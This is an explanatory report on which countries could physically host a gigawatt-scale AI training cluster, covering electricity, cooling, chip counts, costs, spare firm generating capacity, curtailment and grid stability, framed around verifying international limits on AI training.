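# Which countries could physically host a gigawatt-scale AI training cluster

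## What a gigawatt training cluster is and what it needs from its host country

A gigawatt-scale training cluster is a group of AI chips at one site, networked to train a single model and drawing about one gigawatt of electricity in total. Training is the stage at which a model learns from data. Developers prefer to do it in one place because the chips have to exchange results constantly. The largest known sites are all in the United States. Proposals for international limits on AI training have raised the question of where else such a cluster could be built. The answer depends mostly on physical factors: electricity, cooling, fiber links, a way to bring in heavy hardware, workers, and the time needed to put these in place.

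A gigawatt cluster's main requirement is electricity. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks these sites from satellite images and building permits, argues in *What you need to know about AI data centers* that power decides which countries can host them and that distance from users matters surprisingly little. Land matters little too, since the site at Abilene, Texas, covers only about 3.5 square kilometers. One gigawatt is a modest load for a big economy. On Epoch's figures, it is roughly 3 percent of Britain's average generation and under 1 percent of Japan's. In a country that generates a tenth as much as Britain, the same cluster would take about 30 percent.

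### Gigawatts and gigawatt-hours

A gigawatt (GW) is a billion watts. It measures how fast a load uses electricity, while a gigawatt-hour is the amount a one-gigawatt load uses in an hour. A cluster that drew a full gigawatt for all 8,760 hours of a year would use 8,760 gigawatt-hours, or 8.76 terawatt-hours (TWh). Seattle uses about 9 TWh a year. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) equates a one-gigawatt site with around a million American homes.

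Confusing gigawatts with terawatt-hours leads to bad conclusions about hosts. A country that exports 9 TWh a year exports about as much electricity as a cluster uses, but if it exports nearly all of it in a few wet months, it can't run a cluster on that surplus in the dry ones.

Sites don't draw their maximum power all year. Epoch AI puts average consumption at 60 to 80 percent of capacity, because chips sometimes sit idle and equipment needs maintenance. That would bring annual consumption down to between 5.3 and 7 TWh. The lower average saves the host fuel or reservoir water, but it doesn't much reduce the generating capacity the host needs, since it must still meet the full load when it comes. The host therefore needs spare firm capacity, which is output it can count on at the hour of greatest need after supplying its own customers, holding its reserves and meeting its binding export commitments.

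### IT power, facility power and PUE

The computers use only part of the gigawatt. IT power is what the computing equipment draws. Facility power, which the host must supply, also includes cooling and electrical losses. The ratio of facility power to IT power is called power usage effectiveness, or PUE. At a PUE of 1.2, a site needs another 20 watts for every 100 watts its computing equipment draws.

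PUE varies with the weather. Epoch AI's *Methodology* distinguishes average PUE over a period from peak PUE, the ratio of total facility capacity to IT capacity, which tends to be slightly higher because hot days require more cooling. Google's data centers had an average PUE of 1.09 in 2025. A host has to plan for peak PUE, which Epoch assumes is 1.2 for the biggest cloud companies and 1.4 for everyone else, unless it has better evidence about a particular site.

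One gigawatt of facility power leaves about 833 megawatts (MW) for computing at a PUE of 1.2, and 714 MW, a seventh less, at 1.4. Announcements can mislead because a site with one gigawatt of *IT* power needs 1.2 to 1.4 GW from its host at these PUEs.

### How many chips a gigawatt feeds

AI chips are installed in racks, which are cabinets a little over two meters tall. The standard rack from the American chip designer NVIDIA holds 72 chips. If each rack draws 140 kilowatts (kW), 833 MW can power about 6,000 racks, or roughly 430,000 chips.

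The 140 kW figure is the top of the range for one recent generation of rack, NVIDIA's GB300. ServerSimply's *Inside Supermicro GB300 NVL72*, a reseller's page that draws on the server maker Supermicro's brochure, lists 132 to 140 kW. NVIDIA's *Hardware* guide gives approximately 120 kW for the previous rack, the GB200. Figures for the current generation, Vera Rubin, are much higher. NVIDIA uses 227 kW per rack for planning at the chips' highest power setting, and Hashrate Index, a trade blog, lists about 190 kW at the more economical setting. These are mostly design ratings, and a rack's actual draw varies with its workload.

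The simple division also omits the IT power used by switches between the racks, storage and management computers. Epoch AI allows 14 percent on top of the servers' power for these, which leaves about 731 MW of the 833 MW for the racks themselves.

| Rack (72 chips each) | Power per rack | Chips if racks take all 833 MW | Chips after network and storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| GB200 | 120 kW | 500,000 | 439,000 |
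| GB300 | 140 kW | 429,000 | 376,000 |
| Vera Rubin, economical setting | 190 kW | 316,000 | 277,000 |
| Vera Rubin, highest setting | 227 kW | 264,000 | 232,000 |

So 430,000 chips per gigawatt is a fair round number for the Blackwell generation (GB200 and GB300) but too high for new hardware. NVIDIA advertises 40,000 Rubin chips in a 100 MW site, or 400,000 per gigawatt, but that figure assumes software that moves unused power allowance from rack to rack. NVIDIA says this fits in up to 40 percent more chips, though it acknowledges that training leaves less unused power to shift than inference (running a finished model for users). Without the 40 percent gain, the figure is about 286,000, close to the table's figure for the economical setting.

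A gigawatt cluster can have fewer chips and still do more computing. In the low-precision arithmetic that new models increasingly use, a Vera Rubin rack has a rated training speed of 2,520 petaflops (a petaflop is a million billion calculations per second), against 1,080 for NVIDIA's GB300 rack. Even with the Vera Rubin racks at their highest power setting, a gigawatt therefore provides over 40 percent more rated computing. Power is a more stable measure for a host country, since a gigawatt cluster puts the same demand on the grid whichever generation of chips it uses.

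### The largest sites today

Several sites have reached this scale. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), updated on November 6, ranked Amazon's site for the AI company Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, first, with about 1,037 MW of IT power. Colossus 2 in Memphis, owned by Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, had about 946 MW, and OpenAI's Stargate site at Abilene had about 824 MW. By the end of the month, Epoch AI had raised its figure for Colossus 2 to 1,246 MW, which put that site first.

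The order of the three sites is uncertain. Epoch mostly infers IT power from the cooling equipment visible outside the buildings, or from the number and type of chips where it knows them, and it estimates that 80 percent of its figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For New Carlisle, that gives a range of about 740 to 1,450 MW. The sites look more alike in facility power. With Epoch's default ratios, all three would need a supply of more than a gigawatt, even on the early-November figures.

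Epoch's database covers an estimated 46 percent of the world's AI computing, so a comparable site could exist elsewhere. It would be hard to miss, because a gigawatt of cooling equipment has to sit outdoors. Epoch has published a comparison for only one prominent Chinese site, Huawei's at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

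The largest AI sites are also growing beyond one gigawatt. Epoch finds that the record power capacity for a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, and Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin should reach about 2,263 MW of IT power in 2028 if the company keeps to its plans.

### What one training run uses

A single training run may use only part of a site's capacity. Operators split sites among many jobs and sometimes among several companies. The final run that produces a model is also a small part of the computing used to develop it. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, reports that final runs take less than a quarter of research computing at each of the three developers for which Epoch has estimates, and that experiments and abandoned models take much of the rest.

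The largest training run on the public record draws much less power than the largest sites. Poleg's *Frontier training power draw* charts Epoch's estimates up to August 2026 and puts the record at just over 100 MW, about twenty times the figure for GPT-3 in 2020, or growth of around 60 percent a year. In a 2025 forecast, Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute found faster growth, 2.2 times a year, and expected the largest runs to draw between 4 and 16 GW by 2030. In July 2026, Ostrovsky put the growth at roughly a doubling each year. Most of the growth comes from using more chips, since the draw per chip rises by only a few percent a year.

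These numbers are hard to reconcile. Epoch put the record training run above 100 MW in August 2025, and a year of doubling should have raised that to 200 MW or more. Poleg warns that public data on power is sparse, so the most likely explanation is that larger runs have happened but their power figures aren't public. Starting from 100 MW in mid-2025, a run would fill a one-gigawatt site around mid-2028 at Epoch's growth rate and around 2030 at the slower one.

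A country that can't host a gigawatt cluster might still host one a tenth that size, which would be enough to match the largest documented training run. A gigawatt is a demanding threshold, suited to the training runs of the next few years.

### What a gigawatt costs

Epoch AI estimates that a training cluster costs $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, or about $30 billion per gigawatt of facility power. Of the $38 billion, $26 billion goes on servers and the network between them, and $12 billion on buildings, land and utility connections. Hardware is therefore a little over two thirds of the total, and the chips alone are somewhat less, since the $26 billion also covers the rest of each server and the network.

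Costs probably haven't dropped, although an older Epoch figure of $44 billion that still circulates makes it look as if they have. That figure was per gigawatt of server power, which excludes switches and storage. Dividing it by 1.14 to allow for them gives $38.6 billion.

These costs do not include a power plant. Bye's *Can We Build a Five Gigawatt Data Center?* cites an Epoch estimate of about $3.5 billion for a gas plant large enough to run a one-gigawatt site, which is small compared with the cost of the hardware.

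Electricity costs even less. Epoch AI estimates that a US site with one gigawatt of IT power costs $8.5 billion a year, with capital costs spread over the life of the equipment. Under the model's assumptions (8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, 71 percent utilization, a PUE of 1.14), electricity accounts for about $590 million of that, or 7 percent, so doubling the price of power would add 7 percent to the total. Reliable electricity that is available soon, even at a higher price, is therefore a bigger advantage for a host country than very cheap electricity.

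### Why havens come up

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how governments could check that nobody is conducting a training run above an agreed size. Inspectors would locate the AI chips, exclude facilities too small to matter, and verify what the rest were doing, for instance by re-running part of the declared work. Nearly all of this requires the cooperation of the country where the chips are, which a country outside the agreement does not owe. Such a country is a haven if it hosts AI computing that the agreement forbids or restricts. Scher and Thiergart expect a state that cheats in secret to spread its training over many small facilities, perhaps of 5,000 chips each. A gigawatt site is a poor way to cheat in secret because satellites can see it. A gigawatt haven would therefore operate openly, and the agreement's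 members would know which country to pressure. Scher and Thiergart also point out that concentrating AI computing in few places reduces the number of governments whose participation is crucial. By the same logic, an agreement would be easier to reach if only a few countries were physically able to host a large cluster.

### Three grades and the supplier test

Countries fall into three grades. A country *could host now* if its power, cooling, fiber and access for heavy equipment would be ready by the time a developer starting today had the buildings and chips ready. It *could host after about five years of building* if it lacks something it could add in that time with foreign help, such as a power station, a transmission line or a submarine cable. It is a *notional* host if people name it as a possible location but there is at least one physical condition it couldn't meet within about five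 years. The weakest condition sets the grade, so a large hydropower surplus doesn't make up for having no way to move a 300-ton transformer to the site.

If Epoch's forecast for 2030 holds, a country that opens its first one-gigawatt site in 2031 will be well behind the frontier. If an agreement had stopped the frontier from advancing, the same site could be the largest in the world.

The second test is whether the grade would hold if foreign suppliers refused to sell or lend to the project. These suppliers include chip designers, makers of turbines, transformers and cooling equipment, engineering firms, and banks. Nearly every host fails this test on chips, because very few countries can make them and the cluster can't run without them. The result also depends on which suppliers refuse. Huawei's chips give China an alternative to NVIDIA's, so a refusal by the United States and its allies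 would matter less than a refusal by everyone, although Horinger suggests the alternative is still far behind.

The test separates countries better on requirements other than chips. A dam that already runs will keep running after a foreign turbine maker withdraws support, at least until something breaks, but a gas plant still on order may never arrive. Timing matters for the cluster as a whole too, because a supplier's refusal before delivery stops the project, while a later refusal leaves the host with working chips and a shrinking stock of spare parts.

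## How to work out a country's spare firm generating capacity

A country's electricity statistics usually start with installed capacity, the total rated maximum output of its power plants. This figure alone is a poor guide to whether the country could supply a gigawatt cluster. *Siting and Curtailment Depth Limit the Grid Headroom* (Johnson, Blanford and Bistline, 2026) gives about 1,240 GW of generating and storage capacity in the continental United States. *Rethinking Load Growth* (Norris, Profeta and colleagues, 2025) puts peak summer demand there at about 777 GW. The 463 GW difference would be enough for hundreds of clusters if all of it were available, but PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of thirteen eastern and midwestern states, couldn't buy enough capacity to meet its own reliability requirement for the year beginning in June 2027. It fell 6,623 MW short, according to its *2027/2028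 Base Residual Auction Report* (2025).

### Installed, available and firm capacity

Available capacity is what the plants could produce on a particular day, excluding units under repair or short of fuel or water. Firm capacity is a forecast of how much installed capacity planners can count on at the hour of greatest need. They calculate it by multiplying the installed capacity of each type of plant by a percentage and adding up the results.

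PJM rates each type of plant by comparing it with an imaginary one that never fails. A rating of 78 percent means that 100 MW of that type does as much for the grid's reliability as 78 MW of perfect capacity. PJM's *ELCC Class Ratings for the 2028/2029 Base Residual Auction* lists nuclear plants at 96 percent, coal at 85 percent and combined-cycle gas plants, which use their exhaust heat to generate more power, at 78 percent.

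Thermal plants can't be counted at full capacity because they break down and their fuel doesn't always arrive. PJM counts 67 percent of a simple gas turbine's capacity as firm, or 79 percent if it can also burn oil. The discount for breakdowns depends on who supplies the parts. If foreign manufacturers stop servicing a country's turbines, as they have in some sanctioned states, less and less of the plants' capacity is available, even though the statistics still list their full rated output.

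PJM credits hydropower plants that depend on the day's river flow with 35 percent of their rated capacity. In a country with a marked dry season, the firm capacity of these plants is their output in the driest months of a dry year, which can be a small fraction of the rating. A dam with a large reservoir can often run near full output for the few hours of a peak, but only for as long as the water lasts.

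PJM counts only 7 to 10 percent of a solar farm's rated capacity as firm, mainly because its shortages come in winter. PJM's *Discussion of Preliminary ELCC Class Ratings for Period 2027-2035* attributes 58 percent of the modeled shortage hours in 2027 to conditions like those of two days, January 7, 2014, and December 24, 2022. Solar can contribute more in a hot country. Paraguay's demand reached a record 5,280 MW at 14:12 on a 37°C day in December 2025, according to The Asunción Times' *Itaipu Makes History*, when solar panels there would have been producing. Their value would fall as the country built more of them, because the hardest hour to serve would move to the evening, when air conditioners are still running and the sun has set. Where demand already peaks after dark, solar without batteries adds no firm capacity.

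No country can simply borrow PJM's percentages, which also change over time. In PJM's *Preliminary ELCC Class Ratings*, the rating for onshore wind rises from 34 percent in 2028/29 to 41 percent three years later, then falls to 18 percent by 2042/43 as the mix of plants and the pattern of demand change.

### The formula

The whole calculation fits on one line:

*spare firm capacity = firm capacity + firm imports − peak demand − reserve margin − binding exports*

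Firm imports are deliveries that a neighbor has contracted to make at the hour of greatest need, over lines that already exist. Neighbors often share a heat wave or drought, and a contract is worth less if the seller is likely to be short at the same time. Binding exports are those the country can't stop without breaking a contract or treaty. Exports it can stop at will don't belong in the formula, because the cluster could use that power instead.

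The reserve margin covers unexpected plant failures and demand above the forecast. Planners set it as a percentage of peak demand, often about 15 percent.

A hypothetical example shows how much these subtractions matter. A country has 6 GW of hydropower, 2 GW of gas plants and 1 GW of solar. Its demand peaks at 3.9 GW on dry-season evenings, when its dams can reliably supply only half their rated capacity. It has no firm imports and must export 0.5 GW under a treaty.

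| | Installed (GW) | Counted at | Firm (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydropower | 6 | 50% | 3.0 |
| Gas | 2 | 90% | 1.8 |
| Solar | 1 | 0% | 0 |
| All plants | 9 | | 4.8 |
| Peak demand | | | −3.9 |
| Reserve margin (15% of peak) | | | −0.6 |
| Binding exports | | | −0.5 |
| Spare firm capacity | | | **−0.2** |

Installed capacity exceeds the peak by 5.1 GW, yet the country is about 0.2 GW short before a cluster arrives.

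A one-gigawatt cluster needs 1.15 GW of spare firm capacity at a 15 percent reserve margin, because it raises peak demand and the reserve required on top of it. This country would have to add about 1.3 GW of firm capacity, or roughly 1.5 GW of new gas plants counted at the same 90 percent. Solar without storage would not help, however much the country built.

The result is sensitive to the percentages. With PJM's 78 percent for gas, the shortfall doubles to about 0.4 GW. With PJM's 35 percent for hydropower, and gas still at 90 percent, the shortfall is 1.1 GW. The 15 percent margin may be too strict, because discounting each plant for breakdowns and then keeping a full margin partly counts the same breakdowns twice. Halving the margin turns the shortfall into a surplus of about 0.1 GW, still far below what the cluster needs.

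The season in which demand peaks matters most. If the peak came in the wet months, with the dams at 90 percent, the same country would have 2.2 GW to spare at that hour. An analyst would then have to repeat the calculation for the dry season, with that season's lower demand, and use the lower of the two results.

### The separate check on annual energy

A country with enough generating capacity can still run out of fuel or water, so a second calculation is needed for annual energy. Generation in a dry year plus contracted imports, minus the country's consumption and contracted exports, has to cover the cluster's use, which is 8.76 TWh a year if it runs constantly at full power, or somewhat less otherwise.

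Suppose the invented country's average demand is 60 percent of its peak, or 20.5 TWh a year, and its exports run all year and take 4.4 TWh. In a normal year its dams might run at 45 percent of their rating on average, its gas plants at 90 percent and its solar farms at 20 percent, for a total of 41.2 TWh. After demand and exports, 16.3 TWh is left, nearly twice what the cluster could use. If the dams manage only 30 percent in a dry year, 8.4 TWh is left.

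So the country passes the annual energy check but fails the capacity check. Most of its surplus comes in the wet months, so the energy check also has to be done month by month. Systems with large reservoirs tend to pass the capacity check and fail the energy check, because they have enough turbines to meet demand on any evening but too little water to run them hard all winter.

### Screening eighteen countries

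Many countries don't publish all the data for the full calculation in one place. Two cruder ratios can narrow the field first: a gigawatt as a share of peak demand, and 8.76 TWh (a gigawatt used continuously for a year) as a share of annual generation.

A cluster drawing a constant gigawatt uses 8.76 TWh a year. In a country that uses most of its own electricity, peak demand is well above average output, so a gigawatt is a smaller share of peak demand than 8.76 TWh is of annual generation. The reverse can be true of big exporters such as Paraguay, whose average output is higher than its record domestic peak.

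| Country | Annual generation (TWh) | 8.76 TWh as share of generation | 1 GW as share of peak demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 10,578 | 0.08% | under 0.08% |
| United States | 4,520 | 0.19% | 0.13% |
| Russia | 1,193 | 0.7% | under 0.7% |
| France | about 530 | 1.7% | under 1.7% |
| Canada | over 500 | under 1.8% | under 1.8% |
| Iran | 396 | 2.2% | under 2.2% |
| Saudi Arabia | over 350 | under 2.5% | under 2.5% |
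| Kazakhstan, Norway, UAE | 100 to 200 | 4 to 9% | under 9% |
| Kuwait, Qatar | 40 to 100 | 9 to 22% | under 22% |
| Paraguay | 53 | 17% | 19% |
| Laos | 30 to 60 | 15 to 29% | above 15% |
| Ethiopia, Iceland, Turkmenistan | 15 to 40 | 22 to 58% | under 58% |
| Bhutan | under 20 | above 44% | above 44% |

The totals for China, the United States, Russia and Iran are 2025 figures from Ember, an energy think tank, reported in Pew Research Center's *Electricity generation has grown much more quickly in Asia than elsewhere*. France's total is derived from Epoch AI's estimate that 30 GW would take about half of the country's average output, and Paraguay's is for 2023. The ranges are rough orders of magnitude for the mid-2020s, accurate enough to sort countries but not to plan a power station.

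In *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) use a similar ratio, a region's projected data-center demand divided by its generating capacity, and set thresholds at 0.10, 0.25 and 0.40. Above 0.25, they say, a region may need dedicated transmission lines or extra plants for the peak. If the thresholds are applied to annual generation, a country hosting a single gigawatt cluster would need to generate at least about 88 TWh a year to stay within the first, 35 TWh for the second and 22 TWh for the third. Most of the larger countries in the table generate well over 88 TWh, while Iceland and Bhutan generate less than 22 TWh.

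The method is rough because it applies no discount to any plant and ignores when the demand arrives. A high ratio makes data centers one of the main uses of the power system, but it doesn't make hosting impossible, since Ireland's ratio is projected to be near 0.5 in 2030.

The table omits installed capacity because it adds little information. Paraguay has 8.8 GW in three large hydropower plants, according to Climatescope, a survey of energy markets. That is 1.7 times its record peak demand, close to the American ratio of 1.6. But Paraguay exports much of its surplus under treaties with its neighbors, while most of the American surplus disappears once you apply PJM-style discounts and subtract reserve margins.

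Total installed capacity for another country can be calculated from *Renewable Energy Statistics 2026* (2026) by the International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA). It lists each country's renewable capacity and the renewable share of total capacity, and dividing the first by the second gives the total. The result is imprecise for countries with almost no renewables because the share is rounded. With 40 MW of renewables and a share that rounds to 0.2 percent, the total could be anywhere from 16 to 27 GW. IRENA marks figures that are estimates or come from unofficial sources, and these marks are worth checking for smaller countries.

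Peak demand is harder to find. IRENA doesn't list it, and the figures come mostly from national grid companies. Even annual generation data is published late. *Global Electricity Review 2026* (Fulghum, Suarez and colleagues, 2026) has 2025 data for 91 of the 215 countries it covers. Those 91 account for 93 percent of the world's electricity, so the gaps are mostly in small countries. New dams also quickly make older figures out of date. IRENA's *Renewable capacity highlights* (2026) lists Ethiopia and Bhutan among the countries that each added more than 0.5 GW of hydropower in 2025.

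Even with perfect data, the two ratios would leave out most of what the formula captures. Both treat a dam the same in flood and in drought, and neither accounts for exports the country has promised. National totals also leave out the limits on transmission between regions, so a site at one end of a large country may not be able to use a surplus at the other. Recorded peak demand includes only the demand that the grid company met. Where the company cuts off customers on hot afternoons, as Iran's has done, the true peak is higher, and the country looks better supplied than it is.

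The ratios are most useful for ruling countries out. A country where the cluster's load would equal a fifth or more of peak demand almost certainly needs new power plants before it can host one. A small share doesn't prove there is spare capacity, as PJM's shortfall shows.

### Loads that accept brief cuts

All of this assumes that the cluster needs its full gigawatt at all hours. If it can use less when the grid is under stress, it adds less to peak demand, and the country may not need new plants for it.

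Norris and colleagues, at Duke University, estimated how much room this creates in the United States. They took hourly demand from 2016 to 2024 for 22 grid operators, which together serve 95 percent of the country's peak load. For each operator they treated the highest summer peak and the highest winter peak in those nine years as the most that planners had prepared to serve. They then added a constant new load to every hour and counted whatever went over that ceiling as power the new customer would have to give up:

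*cut in an hour = existing demand + new load − seasonal peak (or zero, if that is negative)*

*curtailment rate = all cuts in a year ÷ (new load × 8,760 hours)*

Finally they solved for the size of new load at which the curtailment rate, averaged over the nine years, reached a chosen limit.

| Curtailment rate | New load the US could add | Hours a year with some cut | Average length of a cut |
|---|---|---|---|
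| 0.25% | 76 GW | 85 | 1.7 hours |
| 0.5% | 98 GW | 177 | 2.1 hours |
| 1% | 126 GW | 366 | 2.5 hours |
| 5% | 215 GW | 1,848 | 4.5 hours |

At a curtailment rate of 0.5 percent, a one-gigawatt cluster would give up about 44 gigawatt-hours a year. Spread over 177 hours, that is an average cut of about a quarter of its load. The new load keeps at least half of its power in 88 percent of the hours with a cut.

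American grids have room for new demand because their average demand is only 53 percent of their peak. Grids have the least room when average demand in their busiest season is close to that season's peak. The ratio between the two explains 86 percent of the variation in room between operators at a 5 percent curtailment rate, but only 48 percent at a 0.5 percent rate.

Norris and colleagues call the result a first-order estimate. They left out transmission limits and the time plants need to start up or change output, which would reduce the room for new load. But they did not count the reserves that operators hold above their historical peaks, which would increase it.

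Johnson and colleagues at the Electric Power Research Institute tested the idea with a model that calculates hour by hour which plants run and where the new loads go. They used the 2024 American generating fleet and assumed that no region had capacity beyond its reserve requirement. Up to 10 GW of new load could be added without cuts, mainly because existing batteries could shift their output. At 50 GW, the cuts came to less than 0.1 percent of the new load's annual energy, close to the Duke result.

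But at 50 GW, 14 of the 16 regions had at least one hour in which the new loads had to give up more than 90 percent of their power. This is consistent with the Duke figures, since most cuts can be shallow even if the worst are nearly total. A flexible cluster therefore has to be able to shut down or run on its own generators, if only for a few hours a year.

Location mattered almost as much. When the model put the new loads where companies have announced data centers, the region that includes Virginia needed cuts in more than 550 hours a year. In September 2026, Emerald AI, Google and NVIDIA launched an alliance to promote flexible data centers. The alliance claims that the existing US grid could take roughly 100 GW. Johnson and colleagues think the practical figure is about half that, and regard their own estimates as upper bounds.

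### Whether a training run can stop

Norris and colleagues describe training as deferrable, unlike serving users, who expect an immediate answer. In principle this is right, because training software regularly saves the state of the model and an interrupted run can restart from the last saved copy. The run loses the work done since then and the time it spends switched off.

There is less evidence from operating sites. Johnson and colleagues cite a demonstration in which an AI data center cut its power by 25 percent for three hours, much less than the cuts in the worst hours of their model. Norris and colleagues mention a bitcoin miner in Texas that at times cut its load by 95 percent, but mining machines work independently. The chips in a training run wait for one another, so slowing some of them slows them all. A site that also runs experiments could make many of the shallower cuts by stopping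 the experiments first and leaving the main run alone.

The cost is modest compared with waiting for a power station. At Epoch AI's figure of $8.5 billion a year for a site with one gigawatt of IT power, losing 0.5 percent of the year's computing costs about $43 million, and losing 5 percent about $425 million. Epoch says developers desperate for power may accept such an arrangement, with large cuts between 1 and 5 percent of the time.

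Diesel generators could power the site during the cuts instead. In the United States, air-pollution permits limit how long they can run, and a gigawatt of diesel generators might reach that limit in a few hours. A haven could set looser rules, but it would still have to import a gigawatt of generators that would stand idle nearly all year, and suppliers could refuse to sell them.

### Small grids and hydropower

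The American results are hard to transfer to most of the countries in the screening table, and the simplest reason is grid size. At a 0.25 percent curtailment rate, Norris and colleagues found room for new load equal to about 10 percent of the combined peak. A grid with the average American load shape would therefore need a peak of about 10 GW to fit in one gigawatt, or about 6 GW at a 1 percent curtailment rate. Paraguay's record peak is 5.3 GW, below both thresholds. In the United States, 6 of the 22 operators had room for less than 1 GW at the 0.25 percent rate, and two did at 1 percent.

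Small grids also cope poorly with sudden changes in supply or demand. Norris and colleagues cite tests in which data centers typically shed 10 percent of their load within 6 to 15 minutes. That is fast enough to help on a hot afternoon that the grid company has forecast, but far too slow when a large power station fails and the grid has only seconds to respond. A sudden disconnection of the cluster itself poses a similar danger.

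Spare capacity also depends on how demand varies over the day and year. The American utilities most like those in the Gulf states are probably the two Arizona utilities in the Duke study, which have the lowest average use of their capacity and therefore a lot of room outside the summer. For one of them, 92 percent of the cuts fell in summer. Gulf summers are longer, so cuts there would probably be more frequent. Iceland, by contrast, has few idle hours to fill, because aluminum smelters use most of its electricity and run day and night.

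The Duke method doesn't work for hydropower. It works for an American gas plant that is idle in April because the plant could run if someone paid for the fuel. A hydro turbine that is idle in the dry season has no water, and cutting demand for two hours can't make up for a season-long shortage.

In its dry season, the invented country has 4.8 GW of firm capacity, of which 1.1 GW goes to reserves and exports. A flexible cluster could draw its full gigawatt only while the rest of the country used less than 2.7 GW, about 70 percent of the peak. It would get nothing once that demand passed 3.7 GW, and it would face cuts nearly every evening for months. A country with large reservoirs could reduce these cuts by saving water overnight, but in a drought it would still have to choose between supplying the cluster one month and its own customers the next.

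## How large a grid must be to carry a one-gigawatt customer

A country with enough spare firm capacity may still be unable to connect the cluster, because the grid also has to stay stable in the seconds after a sudden loss. Under the N-1 rule, operators run their grids so that losing any single power station, line or customer doesn't cause a blackout. They must therefore keep enough fast reserve ready at all hours to cover the largest single loss. Continental Europe plans for a loss of 3 GW, about two big nuclear reactors, which is under 1 percent of its peak demand. On a grid with 5 GW of demand, a one-gigawatt cluster would be a fifth of the load and very probably the largest possible single loss.

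A grid has too much power when it suddenly loses a large customer, just as it has too little when it loses a power station. Grids have historically prepared for big losses of generation but not for sudden losses of demand on this scale, according to *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*, a report by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability standards for the United States and Canada.

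### How fast the frequency moves

The large generators on an alternating-current grid all turn in step, which gives the grid a frequency of 50 or 60 cycles per second (hertz, Hz). If a gigawatt of demand vanishes, the power plants keep producing that gigawatt for a few seconds, and the surplus speeds up their rotors. The frequency starts to rise at this rate:

*initial rate of frequency change = f0 × ΔP / (2 × H × S)*

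Here f0 is the normal frequency, ΔP is the sudden loss in gigawatts, and S is the combined rating of the generators turning in step at that moment. H, the inertia constant, is the number of seconds those generators could produce their rated output from their rotational energy alone, so H times S is the energy stored in the rotors. The formula includes a 2 because that energy grows with the square of the speed, so spinning 1 percent faster takes about 2 percent more energy. H is often 2 to 4 seconds for hydropower units and higher for large steam turbines.

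With f0 = 50 Hz, H = 4 seconds and the loss of a 1 GW load, frequency starts to rise at 1.25 Hz per second in a 5 GW system and at about 0.1 Hz per second in a 60 GW system. The last column of the table gives the time frequency would take, if nothing responded, to reach 51.5 Hz, where many European generators may disconnect.

| Generators turning (GW) | Initial rate (Hz per second) | Time to reach 51.5 Hz |
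|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.6 seconds |
| 5 | 1.25 | 1.2 seconds |
| 10 | 0.63 | 2.4 seconds |
| 20 | 0.31 | 4.8 seconds |
| 60 | 0.10 | 14 seconds |

Generators need a few seconds to cut their output, so the 60 GW system has time to recover but the 5 GW system has almost none.

S depends on which generators are turning at the time, so it can't be read from installed capacity or peak demand. Late on a mild night, a country may have half as many generators turning as it does at its peak. Solar panels, batteries and most wind turbines connect through electronics and add no inertia unless someone has programmed them to imitate it. S should therefore be measured at the hour when the fewest generators are turning, whereas spare firm capacity should be measured at the hour of greatest need.

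Many generators, especially small ones, have relays that disconnect them when the frequency changes too quickly, since a fast change usually means their part of the network has separated from the rest. Britain used to set many of these relays at 0.125 Hz per second. In August 2019, after a lightning strike, the frequency fell faster than that, and the relays disconnected about 350 MW of small generators from a grid already short of power. Automatic equipment then cut off about a million customers. Britain has since raised the setting to 1 Hz per second, and Ireland requires generators to stay connected up to the same rate.

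When a 60 GW system loses a gigawatt, its frequency changes just slowly enough to avoid disconnecting generators, even at the old British setting. In a 5 GW system, the frequency changes fast enough to disconnect them even at the new setting. When the frequency is rising, losing some generators helps at first. But nobody controls how many disconnect, and if too many do, the surplus of power becomes a shortage.

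### What happened in Virginia

Data centers sometimes disconnect themselves from a grid that is working properly. On July 10, 2024, a lightning arrester failed on a 230-kilovolt line in northern Virginia. The line's automatic switches tried to reconnect it three times from each end, which caused six short circuits in 82 seconds. Each lasted 42 to 66 milliseconds and cut the local voltage to between 25 and 40 percent of normal. The utility's equipment cleared all six correctly without disconnecting any data centers.

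About 1,500 MW of data centers disconnected from the grid and switched to backup power. Inside Climate News' *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules* reports that 60 data centers were involved. NERC traced most of the loss to a counting rule in the data centers' controls. After a set number of voltage dips, typically three within a minute, a site switches to backup and stays there until someone reconnects it by hand. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first, and about 1,260 MW disconnected at that moment and stayed off the grid for hours.

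The frequency rose only to 60.047 Hz, because Virginia is part of the Eastern Interconnection, where hundreds of gigawatts of generators run in sync. Voltage climbed to 7 percent above normal, and operators had to switch off equipment that raises it.

A larger event of the same kind followed on July 22, 2026, after a conductor pulled loose on another 230-kilovolt line. Wharton (2026), in *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event*, puts the lost demand at about 3,800 MW, the largest loss PJM has experienced. When the first wave of data centers disconnected, the voltage rose, which caused a second wave to disconnect about a minute later. Demand in the zone of Dominion, the local utility, fell from 17,448 to 13,579 MW, or 22 percent.

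The frequency peaked at 60.092 Hz. Most of the surplus flowed to neighboring grids, as PJM's exports rose by about 3,200 MW in thirty seconds. In an isolated grid of Dominion's size with an inertia constant of 4 seconds, the frequency would initially have risen at about 1.7 Hz per second.

Those events involved many separate buildings. A gigawatt training site would have one owner and probably one protection design, so its parts are even more likely to disconnect from the grid together. In POWER Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, Shalin Savalia, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, blames the 2026 event on reference designs that the industry copied from campus to campus.

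### What regulators have required since

Most of the American response is still voluntary or unfinished. NERC issued an alert in May 2026, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control*, that told grid companies to take seven "essential actions". One is to identify and plan for faults that could take a lot of computing load off the grid at once. Companies had to report on their progress by August, but they face no penalty for skipping the actions.

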